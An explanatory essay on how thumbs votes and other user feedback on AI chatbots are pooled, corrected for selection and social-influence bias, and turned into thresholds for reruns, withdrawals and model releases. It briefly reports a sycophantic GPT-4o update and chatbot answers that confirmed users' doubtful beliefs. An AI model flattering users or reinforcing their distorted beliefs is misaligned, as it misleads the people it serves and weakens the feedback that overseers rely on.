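# How user ratings of deployed AI products are combined and turned into corrective action

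## What happens to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a user gives it?

Most AI chatbots, and many other products that generate text or images, let users rate each output, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons below it. The company collects these ratings along with other usage data and uses them to help decide which answers to show or withdraw, which version of a model to release, and what to train the next version on. The ratings may also serve as a form of oversight, a way to notice that an AI system is behaving badly and get it corrected. Because they come from people using the released product for real tasks, they may reveal problems that testing missed. How well this works depends on how the company processes the ratings and acts on them.

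### What counts as a rating

Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company treats as a rating, although the user may not have meant it as one. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of conversational agents, counts ratings and corrections as explicit feedback, and clicks, skips and time spent on an item as implicit feedback.

Explicit feedback tools differ mainly in how much effort they require from users. Google's chatbot Gemini has buttons for "Good response" and "Bad response", according to the help article *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. After clicking one, a user can pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a comment. Legal complaints go through a separate menu. ChatGPT also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and sometimes shows two answers and asks which the user prefers, as Cooper and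 Zafiroglu describe in *Constraining Participation* (2024). Of the 526 ChatGPT users they surveyed in May 2023, 76.0% had used the thumbs and 29.0% had written a comment. The researchers sought out people who gave feedback, so these figures show which tools are popular among people who give feedback, not how many users give it.

Implicit signals include rephrasing a question, asking for a new answer and leaving. The difference between implicit and explicit feedback can be small. A click on "regenerate" is implicit, but in 2023 ChatGPT then showed a question about whether the new answer was better, worse or the same, and the user's reply was explicit.

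Much recent work looks for feedback in the user's next message. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system in which a second language model reads software engineers' replies to a coding assistant. It records whether each reply expresses approval or complaint and, separately, whether the complaint was fair, leaning towards neutral in doubtful cases. This method can cover far more answers than voting, because nearly every answer in a long conversation gets a reply, whereas users of the coding assistant in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) voted on about 0.6% of turns. But replies can be ambiguous, since a person who asks again may have worded the first request badly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which describes such feedback in its title as "noisy as a learning signal", therefore examines poor prompts as a rival explanation for complaints.

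### Where the vote goes

Companies usually collect the conversation along with the vote. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out of training, according to its help article *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For its commercial products, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. Having the conversation makes a vote much more useful for finding faults, because a thumbs-down alone doesn't show what went wrong.

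In the simplest case, votes go to a monitoring dashboard, where engineers watch the totals. According to a reply in *Do the thumbs up in prod affect LLM understanding*, a thread on the user forum of the business-software company ServiceNow, votes go into a log for engineering teams and are never used for retraining. A forum reply is weak evidence of company policy, but the arrangement is plausible. Other votes go to people who read the conversation. At Google, specially trained teams review Gemini feedback, in some cases because the law requires it.

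Votes also help companies choose between versions of a model. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. A thumbs-down counts against the version that wrote the answer, even if nobody at the company reads that answer. Random assignment spreads habitual complainers evenly across both groups, on average, so a difference in ratings too large to be explained by chance suggests that the versions themselves caused it. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of ChatGPT users before a release. It compares thumbs votes, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

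A vote can also lead the system to revise the answer itself. The clearest public example is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers write and rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. In February 2026 X began testing notes that its language model, Grok, drafts and then revises as ratings and suggestions come in, as Engadget reported in *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) explains that contributors mark a draft "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and may propose changes. Once a draft has five ratings, a scoring program can give it a status. A verdict of "not helpful" is a rerun trigger, a threshold that makes the system generate or revise an answer again. Here the system automatically revises the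 note, weighing the suggestions and checking that the new text differs enough from the old to be worth publishing. The status locks after two weeks without changes.

The help articles in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic explain how they use thumbs votes mention training, analysis or human review. None describes a rule for withdrawing or rerunning a chatbot's answer in response to thumbs-downs.

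### From votes to training

The last place a rating can go is a training set. Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form, the model writes two responses to a prompt and a paid rater picks the better one according to set criteria. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) defines it as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. The chatbot writes more responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers use a reward model because training needs far more scores than people could supply.

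User votes can feed the same process. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot system in public use in which a model produces a score u(x, y) for a conversation x and a response y. The logistic function σ turns the score into a probability p = σ(u) that the user will give a thumbs-up. If the user does, the training penalty is −log p; if not, it is −log(1 − p). When a thumbs-up arrives, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model predicted a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it predicted 0.1. A response without a thumbs-up counts as zero, whether the user disliked it or never thought of voting. The developers tried many signals, including regenerations and emoji reactions, but kept only the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation, and used both to select which responses to train on.

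Raters paid by developers work through assigned prompts under written instructions and judge every item, whereas users rate their own conversations, when they choose to, by their own standards. But users know what they were trying to achieve and sometimes find out whether the answer worked, things a paid rater reading a stranger's prompt often can't know.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' responses to its coding model Composer into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Users don't have to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for this to happen. Each new version goes through automatic tests for regressions before release. In an A/B test, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

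### Five parts of a rating system

Any system that turns ratings into action needs rules for who votes, which votes to pool, how to combine them, when to act and what to do. The unit of aggregation is the thing whose votes the system pools. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many ratings into one score or decision, and the threshold is the score or number of votes at which the product acts. Here is how three of the systems described above handle each step.

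| | Collaborative notes on X | A/B test at OpenAI | Composer at Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Community Notes contributors | A small number of ChatGPT users | Composer users, through their behaviour |
| Unit of aggregation | One version of one note | A model version | A model version |
| Aggregation rule | A statistical model that favours notes with support across viewpoints | Totals of thumbs votes, preferences and usage measures | Conversion of user responses into rewards |
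| Threshold | Five ratings, then cut-offs on the score | Staff judgement, alongside other tests | None for training; no significant regression before release |
| Action | Show the note, revise it or wait | Release the version or hold it back | Change the model |

Of the five, the unit of aggregation is the easiest to overlook, and it limits all the others. An answer in a private chat has one reader. If a second person types the same question, the chatbot will probably word its answer differently, so the two votes apply to different texts. A rule such as "rerun an answer after five thumbs-downs" could therefore never take effect in a private chat. The product could act on a single vote, which amounts to a regenerate button, or pool votes across many answers and act on something larger, such as a topic or a whole model version.

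Pooling votes widely gives a larger sample but can hide a fault. Suppose users cast 100,000 votes on a new model version and 90% are positive, but 200 of the votes concern answers about drug doses, where an error has cut approval from 90% to 40%. The error means 100 fewer positive votes, which lowers the overall approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point, about as much as chance alone would move it. Counting the votes by topic would make the problem obvious, but only if someone had thought to separate drug doses from the rest.

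A shared text can collect many ratings of its own, but they still run short. De and colleagues counted 211,850 ratings and suggestions on 19,146 versions of X's collaborative notes up to 5 May 2026, or about eleven per version. X treats each accepted suggestion as a new note with its own identifier, which divides the ratings among successive versions. The researchers also identify limited human participation as a main bottleneck. Community Notes in general have the same shortage. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think-tank study of seven months of data, found that the vast majority of notes never receive enough ratings for a final decision.

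### What feedback forms capture

Users and companies may also disagree about what a vote rates. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, showed eBay users thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons beneath a single generated item, and the participants differed on whether they were rating that item or the whole feature. A company that treats all such votes as ratings of individual items will misinterpret some of them.

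The finding comes from a wider review of feedback tools by academic researchers and eBay. The team inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no feedback tool, and the team classified the other 32 along 16 dimensions, such as where the entry point is and which reasons the form offers. Then 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, scored a selection of the tools for usability.

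Many of the faults they found affect what a company can learn from its votes. Some products hid the thumbs until the user hovered over or long-pressed the answer, and some accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone. Forms almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Every list of preset reasons covered the quality of the output, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and a few of those lists put these reasons below the top level. Some labels were obscure, such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal". Most products did not explain what would happen to the feedback.

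The team then built a prototype with thumbs, eight optional preset reasons, a text box and a few seconds to withdraw a vote. They tested it with 13 eBay users, who each imagined encountering a problem such as a biased or inaccurate response. The thumbs worked well for unhelpful answers. For problems that seemed more serious, some participants skipped the thumbs, which they saw as only a vote, and looked for a way to report the problem or reach customer support. Participants also tended to read "unsafe" as physical danger. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" route and advise companies to keep the categories for harm and bias on the form even when few people choose them.

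eBay funded the academic authors, employed the other two and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the outside researchers ran the user tests. The more important limit is what the tests measured. They showed whether people could find and understand a form when asked to, not whether they would bother with it unprompted or whether eBay would fix more faults as a result.

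### When ratings amount to oversight

Ratings serve as oversight only if they reveal faults that the developer missed and something changes as a result. A company that learns from ratings that users like shorter answers, and then shortens them, is doing market research rather than oversight.

The same votes can be useful or not depending on when they arrive and what the company uses them for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The company had gone ahead partly because A/B results were favourable. After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and began to withdraw the update within days. Its account does not separate thumbs votes from other complaints, so it is unclear how much the votes helped OpenAI discover the problem.

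Users have difficulty telling whether anything changes. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI, 11.2% recalled any follow-up, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed their reasons for writing. A company can fix a problem without replying. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to systematically collect and analyse data on those systems throughout their lifetime, and Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could help meet that duty. They also note that regulators and standards bodies have so far given companies little concrete guidance on how to collect or process such feedback.

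## Who votes, and who stays silent?

Most answers from AI products never receive a vote. Users choose whether to vote, and their opinion of the answer affects that choice. This causes selection bias, the error that arises when voters differ from non-voters in what the company wants to measure. If voters were a random sample of users, the low voting rate would matter little, because two thousand votes would be enough to measure satisfaction to within about two percentage points.

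### The arithmetic of selective voting

A short formula gives the size of the error. Suppose a share s of users is satisfied. Satisfied users click thumbs-up at rate a, dissatisfied users click thumbs-down at rate b, and nobody votes against their own opinion. The share of votes that are positive is then

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

A hypothetical chatbot gives one answer to each of a million users, and 90% of them are satisfied. If satisfied users vote 0.1% of the time and dissatisfied users 1% of the time, the company receives 900 thumbs-ups and 1,000 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 47%. If the two voting rates are swapped, the same answers receive 9,000 thumbs-ups and 100 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 99%.

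The relationship is simpler in terms of odds, the number of positive opinions for each negative one. The true odds are s/(1 − s), or 9 to 1 in this example, and the odds among the votes are the true odds multiplied by a/b. If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to vote, the odds fall from 9 to 0.9, slightly less than one thumbs-up per thumbs-down. The distortion therefore depends only on the ratio between the two voting rates. A low voting rate by itself makes the sample smaller but doesn't distort the odds.

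Collecting more votes doesn't correct this bias. With the 1,900 votes in the first case, a standard 95% confidence interval for approval runs from about 45% to 50%. With a hundred times as many answers and votes, it runs from 47.1% to 47.6%. The interval narrows around the wrong number because the extra votes are skewed in the same way as the first ones. Confidence intervals measure only the error due to chance, so they don't account for selection bias.

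The company also can't work out the true figure from its own counts. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, point out that the counts supply two equations for three unknowns. In the first case above, 0.09% of answers get a thumbs-up and 0.1% get a thumbs-down. Those numbers fit a product that satisfies 90% of its users, with voting rates of 0.1% among satisfied users and 1% among dissatisfied ones. They also fit a product that satisfies only half of its users, with voting rates of 0.18% and 0.2%. The company needs outside information to tell the two apart, such as ratings from randomly chosen users.

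The gap may be large in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite a deployed system whose feedback implied a quality of 34% before correction and 83% after. For the formula to produce that difference, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. The case comes from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% is an estimate, so the case is better evidence that such gaps are plausible than of their usual size.

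### When a change in ratings is informative

A biased measure can still show whether things are getting better or worse, provided the bias stays the same. The table applies the formula to several changes a company might see.

| What happens | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who vote | Dissatisfied users who vote | Approval shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, critics vote more | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 47% |
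| Answers get worse | 85% | 0.1% | 1% | 36% |
| Critics become twice as likely to vote | 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 31% |
| Everyone becomes twice as likely to vote | 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 47% |
| Starting point, fans vote more | 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Answers get worse | 85% | 1% | 0.1% | 98.3% |

When voting rates stay constant, approval rises and falls with satisfaction, but the size of the change can mislead. The same loss of satisfaction lowers approval by 11 points on the product where critics vote more and by 0.6 points on the product where fans vote more. A company that sees 99% approval could easily dismiss the second drop as noise.

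The third row shows the greater danger, because approval falls further than it does when the answers get worse, even though the answers have not changed. A redesign could cause this by making the thumbs-down button easier to reach. So could a news story about the chatbot's mistakes, or a campaign such as the protests over OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, if it prompted people to vote who would otherwise have stayed silent.

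New users can also change the average. Suppose 90% of a product's existing users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users both vote at a rate of 0.5%, so approval is also 90%. The product then gains an equal number of new users, who are just as satisfied but vote at the rates shown for the critics' product in the first row of the table. Approval falls to 78%, although 90% of users are still satisfied. Existing users can have a similar effect when they take up new tasks. OpenAI's researchers found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from about half in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mostly because existing users changed what they used it for. If people vote differently on recipes than on work emails, comparing approval across that year mixes the effect of the change in use with that of any change in quality.

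A/B tests avoid most of these problems, because a redesign or a news story affects both versions equally. The comparison fails only if a version makes people more or less willing to vote, for example by ending its answers with a request for a thumbs-up.

Surveys of active users also miss some dissatisfied people because they have stopped using the product. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants (2023)* found that users who had an unhelpful interaction with a digital assistant were less likely to use it again in the next few days. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and all of them return, but only 28 of the 40 dissatisfied users do. The share of satisfied users rises from 60% to 68%. Ratings could therefore recover after a bad release without any repair, because the users it annoyed most have left.

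### Evidence from music and shopping

Researchers can measure selection bias by getting people to rate items they did not pick themselves. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) did this on LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service, where listeners could give the current song one to five stars. In August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners joined the study through a link in the player. The researchers asked each of them to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and listeners could play a thirty-second clip of each song first. The main analysis covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs on the list by choice, so the researchers could compare volunteered and requested ratings from the same people.

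Four- and five-star ratings were many times more common among the ratings listeners volunteered than among those listeners were asked for. In about 1,700 cases, the same listener had rated the same song in both sets, and the two scores generally agreed. The difference therefore came from which songs were rated, not from listeners scoring more harshly when asked.

The researchers then used a group of 400 listeners to estimate how likely listeners were to have volunteered a rating for a song, depending on the score they would give it. The chance was 1.4% for a one-star song, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. A five-star song was therefore about sixteen times as likely to have a volunteered rating as a one-star song.

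In a survey, 94% of listeners said they "very often" rated songs they loved, 78% said the same of songs they hated, and 37% of songs they felt neutral about. Dislike seems to have been a strong motive to vote, but LaunchCast used ratings to decide what to play, so listeners probably heard few songs they hated. The sixteen-to-one ratio therefore reflects what people heard as well as what they chose to rate. Chatbot users also influence what they see. For example, someone who stops asking a chatbot for legal advice after a poor answer no longer rates its legal advice.

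Ignoring the missing ratings made predictions less accurate. A model trained on volunteered ratings had an average error of 1.21 stars when predicting scores for the random songs. More complex versions fitted the volunteered ratings better but predicted the random ones slightly worse. A model that accounted for the estimated voting chances had an average error of 0.71 stars.

*Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) covers more than four million Amazon reviews of about 80,000 books, DVDs and videos. Between 72% and 78% of the reviews in each category gave four or five stars. Charts of the ratings typically had a tall peak at five stars, a smaller one at one star and a dip between them, roughly the shape of a J. Among products with at least 20 reviews, a statistical test ruled out a single peak for 90%. An average of three stars usually meant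 that reviewers disagreed, not that they found the product mediocre.

Hu and colleagues attribute the J-shaped distribution of ratings to two kinds of selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which raises the scores, and buyers with strong opinions are more likely to write a review, to "brag or moan", which leaves few moderate ratings. To test this, they asked 66 students to listen to a music CD and rate it, and 60 did so. The students' ratings had a single peak and averaged 3.12, while Amazon reviews of the same CD were J-shaped and averaged 3.54. Only about 10% of the students gave one or five stars, compared with more than 60% of the Amazon reviewers. The more strongly students felt about their rating, the more willing they were to post it.

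The experiment used only one CD. Unlike Amazon's reviewers, the students had not bought it or volunteered to rate it, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from who buys and how much from who chooses to rate. The gap in extreme ratings is still too large to ignore. A thumbs vote may make the selection in who rates worse, because it has no middle option and lukewarm users have to overstate their view or stay silent.

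### What is known about voters on AI products

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not routinely publish what share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answers receive votes, or what kinds of people vote. Cooper and Zafiroglu noted in 2024 that information on how many ChatGPT users give feedback, and on their characteristics, was not freely available. None of the three companies has published a comparison like the one at Yahoo, which compared volunteered and requested ratings from the same users.

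Published voting rates are low and come from narrower settings. In *Reading Between the Lines*, 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant between March and May 2025 voted on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of their conversations. The sample left out people who had made ten or fewer requests, so the rate may not hold for newcomers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that heart reactions appeared on about 0.1% of chatbot messages at Meta, often in emotional conversations, requests for recommendations and personal writing.

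These rates resemble those for other software. In *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources*, Au (2026) draws on two decades of collecting product feedback and puts typical response rates at a fraction of one percent. In his experience, most responses come from people who are upset or excited. When researchers asked users why they had given a negative rating, some said they had misread the scale, clicked by accident or been angry at a different product.

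Mistakes like these matter more when votes are rare, because the many users who don't intend to vote can still do so by accident. The chatbot in the earlier example has 900,000 satisfied users, 900 thumbs-ups and 1,000 thumbs-downs. If one satisfied user in 2,000 hits the thumbs-down by accident, the company receives 450 more negative votes, and approval falls from 47% to 38%.

The bias also does not consistently run in one direction. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys in which negative feedback is 1.5 to 6 times as common as positive feedback across business software, online shopping and helpdesks. Amazon's reviews, by contrast, are heavily skewed towards the positive. A company therefore cannot safely apply another product's correction to its own ratings, or assume that its approval rate is an underestimate because "only angry people vote".

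The best evidence on who votes is Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey of ChatGPT users. Daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used other AI tools before were more likely to have written comments, but both associations were weak. Age and gender made little difference to the type of feedback, although most respondents were young men. Among 78 respondents who had used none of ChatGPT's feedback tools, the most common explanation, given by 35%, was that they did not know about them, so the silence of that group was not a sign of satisfaction. Respondents who had written comments mainly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on a particular use or report a technical fault. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives.

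The researchers recruited people who gave feedback, so the survey does not measure the voting rate among ChatGPT users in general. More than half of the respondents who had used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, which is far above any rate from usage logs. Respondents described their habits from memory, and the survey took place within six months of ChatGPT's release, when its users were early adopters.

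Usage logs give a better picture of what silent users think. In the Google study, a language model labeled about 7% of turns as containing a negative reaction to the previous answer, and about 1% as containing a positive one. Seven percent of 36,000 turns is roughly 2,500 complaints. Even if all 200 votes had been thumbs-downs on those answers, more than nine in ten complaints would have come without a vote. Two researchers checked a sample of the turns labeled negative and agreed with 85% of the labels.

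In the same logs, conversations with negative reactions lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. Frustrated developers therefore saw more answers to vote on, so their conversations count for more when a company pools votes by answer. Developers with more negative messages in the first four weeks were also slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15 and does not establish a cause, but it fits the pattern of dissatisfied users leaving and no longer being counted.

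Some users stay silent because they don't know that anything is wrong, and their missing votes may be the most important ones for oversight. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* describes an automated analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, which looked for cases where the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The analysis found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The paper calls this a lower bound, because a person who acts on bad advice and later regrets it may never return to the conversation to say so. A thumbs-down button therefore does little to capture errors that users discover weeks later.

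Many users in the riskier conversations had also sought out the distortion. Most commonly, a user asked the chatbot to confirm a doubtful belief, then built on it when the chatbot agreed. The formula counts such a user as satisfied. Correcting for selection bias would bring the approval rate closer to the true share of satisfied users, but it would not flag the distortion in these conversations.

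### When voters can see other votes

We have so far treated each vote as one person's independent opinion, which is reasonable for a private chat, where users cannot see how anyone else voted. On a page that shows a running score, such as a public gallery of generated images, earlier votes can influence later ones.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured this influence in an experiment published in 2013. For five months, on a news site where readers could vote comments up or down, they randomly gave some comments a false upvote, gave others a false downvote, and left the rest unchanged. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Random assignment was essential because a comment with a high score may simply be a good comment.

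The next reader was 32% more likely to vote up a comment with a false upvote than an untouched one. Comments with false upvotes ended with ratings 25% higher on average. False downvotes had no such lasting effect, because they prompted other readers to add both downvotes and upvotes, which cancelled out.

A visible upvote could raise later scores by attracting friendlier voters or by changing voters' opinions. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that altered scores increased voting overall, with little evidence that they drew out different kinds of people. Repeated observations of the same users helped the researchers separate the two explanations. The share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so changed opinions account for at least part of the effect.

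Unlike selection bias, this can occur even when everyone votes. It also makes the order of votes important, since an answer whose first reader happens to be friendly may keep its lead. The effect appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved, asked whether readers corrected false downvotes only because the site was generally positive. If so, an unfair downvote might do more lasting damage on a site where users are usually critical.

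## How many votes should it take to trigger action?

If the threshold is too low, the product reruns or withdraws answers that were fine, and if it is too high, users go on reading faulty ones. The right number of votes depends on how strongly each vote points to a fault, how common faults are and how bad each mistake is. This number is easiest to calculate when people vote independently, so a product that assumes they do should hide the running score from each user until they have voted.

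### Scoring an answer with few votes

The simplest aggregation rule subtracts downvotes from upvotes. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, gives an example of how this can mislead. An item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes scores 1,000, while an item with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes scores 200, even though 60% of voters liked the second item and 55% liked the first.

The raw average, upvotes divided by all votes, avoids that problem but doesn't account for how many votes there are. An answer with 5 upvotes out of 5 scores 100% and outranks one with 90 out of 100. But five votes are weak evidence, because an answer that only 80% of voters like would still get upvotes on all of its first five votes about a third of the time.

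A Bayesian average deals with this by giving every answer some imaginary votes to start with. If m is the product's usual approval rate, C is the number of imaginary votes, and the answer has u upvotes out of n real votes, the score is

(Cm + u) / (C + n)

With few real votes, the score stays close to the product's usual rate. As real votes accumulate, the imaginary votes affect the score less. A company should use more imaginary votes (a larger C) if its product's answers differ little in quality, because an unusual early score is then more likely to be due to chance.

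The Wilson lower bound is a more cautious estimate. It is the bottom of a 95% confidence interval for the share of positive votes that the answer would get from a very large number of similar voters. If p is the observed share of upvotes and z is 1.96, the bound is

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The table compares the three scores, using a usual approval rate of 80% and ten imaginary votes for the Bayesian average.

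| Upvotes | Raw average | Bayesian average | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 87% | 57% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 82% | 21% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 44% | 31% |

The Wilson lower bound works well for deciding what to promote, because an answer can't score highly until many people have voted for it. It is the wrong score for deciding what to withdraw, because an answer with a single upvote scores lower in the table than one that 60 of 100 voters disliked. To find answers to withdraw, a product should apply the same formula to the share of downvotes. The lower bound on that share is 0% for the answer with one upvote and 50% for the one with 60 downvotes.

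None of these scores corrects for selection bias.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose p is now the probability that an answer has a real fault, H is the harm of leaving a faulty answer in place, and W is the cost of acting on a sound one. Leaving the answer alone costs pH on average, and acting costs (1 − p)W. Acting is the better choice when pH is larger, which happens when

p > W / (W + H)

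If a fault does four times as much harm as a needless withdrawal, the product should withdraw an answer once the chance of a fault passes 20%.

*Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) uses the same reasoning to rank items. If ranking an item too high is L times as bad as ranking it too low, its score should be set so that its true approval rate has a 1/(1 + L) chance of being lower. Miller suggests an L of 5, which gives a score of 74% for 5 upvotes out of 5 and 86% for 90 out of 100. By the same formula, a 95% Wilson bound corresponds to an L of roughly 39. A company that adopts the bound because it is standard therefore accepts, perhaps without noticing, that ranking an item too high is about 39 times as bad as ranking it too low.

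To use a cost-based threshold, the company also needs to turn votes into a probability that the answer is faulty. This is easiest using odds. Each vote multiplies the odds of a fault by the chance of getting that vote on a faulty answer divided by the chance of getting it on a sound one.

One report may be enough to justify withdrawing an answer if an error in it would be dangerous. Suppose that one drug-dose answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, that a dangerous answer is ten times as likely as a sound one to draw a report, and that leaving the error in place is 500 times as bad as withdrawing a sound answer. Withdrawing an answer is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. Before any report, the chance is 0.1%, which is too low to act on. One report raises it to about 1%, which is high enough to justify withdrawal even though about 99 in 100 of the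 withdrawn answers would be sound.

It can take hundreds of votes to justify acting on a problem with tone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model version is too gushing, and that acting on a normal version would be as bad as failing to act on a gushing one, so the threshold for action is a 50% probability. Voters downvote 25% of answers from a gushing version and 20% from a normal one. Each downvote multiplies the odds that the version is too gushing by 1.25, and each upvote multiplies them by about 0.94. Reaching the threshold would take about 300 votes, 75 of them negative.

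A product can set a different threshold for each action. Sending an answer to a human reviewer takes the reviewer's time whether or not the answer is faulty, so it is worth doing when the expected harm, pH, exceeds the value of that time. A review is usually a smaller loss than a wrongful withdrawal, so the product can request a review on weaker evidence.

Companies have to estimate all these numbers. Experts could check a random sample of answers, and the company could then see how users had voted on the sound and faulty ones. How much weight to give each kind of mistake is harder to settle, partly because different people bear the consequences. A wrong drug dose harms the user, while the company pays for a needless review. A company that counts only its own costs will set the threshold too high.

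### What a rerun trigger does to good answers

Suppose a product reruns a shared answer if at least three of its first four votes are negative. If 20% of the votes on good answers are negative, the chance of exactly three downvotes is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8, or 2.56%, and the chance of four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The product would therefore rerun about 2.7% of good answers, or about 27,000 per million.

If 60% of the votes on faulty answers are negative, the rule triggers a rerun for 48% of those answers. If 1% of a million answers are faulty, the product would rerun about 4,750 faulty answers and 26,900 good ones. Roughly six out of seven reruns would be unnecessary, because good answers are so much more common.

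The next table shows how other rules would perform with the same voters.

| Rule | Good answers rerun, per million | Faulty answers rerun |
|---|---|---|
| First vote is negative | 200,000 | 60% |
| At least 3 of 4 negative | 27,200 | 48% |
| At least 5 of 8 negative | 10,400 | 59% |
| At least 10 of 20 negative | 2,600 | 87% |

Waiting for 20 votes instead of four catches more faults and causes far fewer false alarms, but it exposes more people to each fault. At a voting rate of 0.6%, like that of Google's coding assistant, collecting four votes takes about 670 readers and collecting 20 takes about 3,300. A product could use both thresholds, sending an answer to a reviewer when three out of four votes are downvotes and rerunning it automatically only when ten out of 20 are.

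A rerun creates a new item, so the vote count has to start again from zero. The old votes apply to text that users no longer see, and if the product kept them, the new answer would begin with three downvotes out of four and immediately trigger another rerun.

Votes on a replaced answer are still useful evidence about the question. A rerun helps when the model made a chance mistake, but a model that has learned a false fact will often repeat it. If three answers in a row to the same question trigger reruns, the model may have a persistent fault, or users may disagree about what a good answer is. A fourth rerun is unlikely to fix either problem, so a person should look at the question.

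### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

The 2.7% figure applies to a single check, after the fourth vote. Suppose the product instead checks after every vote whether at least three of the latest four are negative. Each new vote could then trigger a rerun of a good answer. The chance that this has happened rises to 24% by the 20th vote and 78% by the 100th. Popular answers would be affected most because they get more votes.

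A/B tests have the same problem when staff watch the results and stop as soon as a difference looks significant. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) gives the example of a test that compares two equally good versions at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Checking after every observation, up to 150, raises the rate to 26.1%. If the checking can go on forever, the rate reaches 100% (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015, *Always Valid Inference*).

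One remedy is to fix the number of votes in advance and check the results only once, but this suits oversight poorly because a company that sees signs of serious harm can't reasonably wait for the test to end. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one than a single check would need.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes its use in drug safety, where researchers update a running score as reports arrive and compare it with an upper and a lower limit. The same method works for a rerun trigger. In the example above, a downvote is three times as likely on a faulty answer as on a good one, and an upvote is half as likely, so the score, which starts at 1, triples with each downvote and halves with each upvote. If the product reruns an answer when the score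 reaches 80, four downvotes in a row trigger a rerun by bringing the score to 81. With one upvote among them, it takes five downvotes.

This rule fires on at most one good answer in 80, however often the product checks the score. For a good answer, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each bet has a 20% chance of tripling the money and an 80% chance of halving it, so on average the amount stays the same. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 80 chance of ever reaching $80.

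Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, extend this approach to comparisons between versions. Their test needs only the number of events each version produces, such as errors or, in a chatbot, downvotes. If two equally good versions receive equal traffic, the next downvote is equally likely to come from either. If a of the first n downvotes are for the new version, and C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n, the simplest form of the score is

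2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, a))

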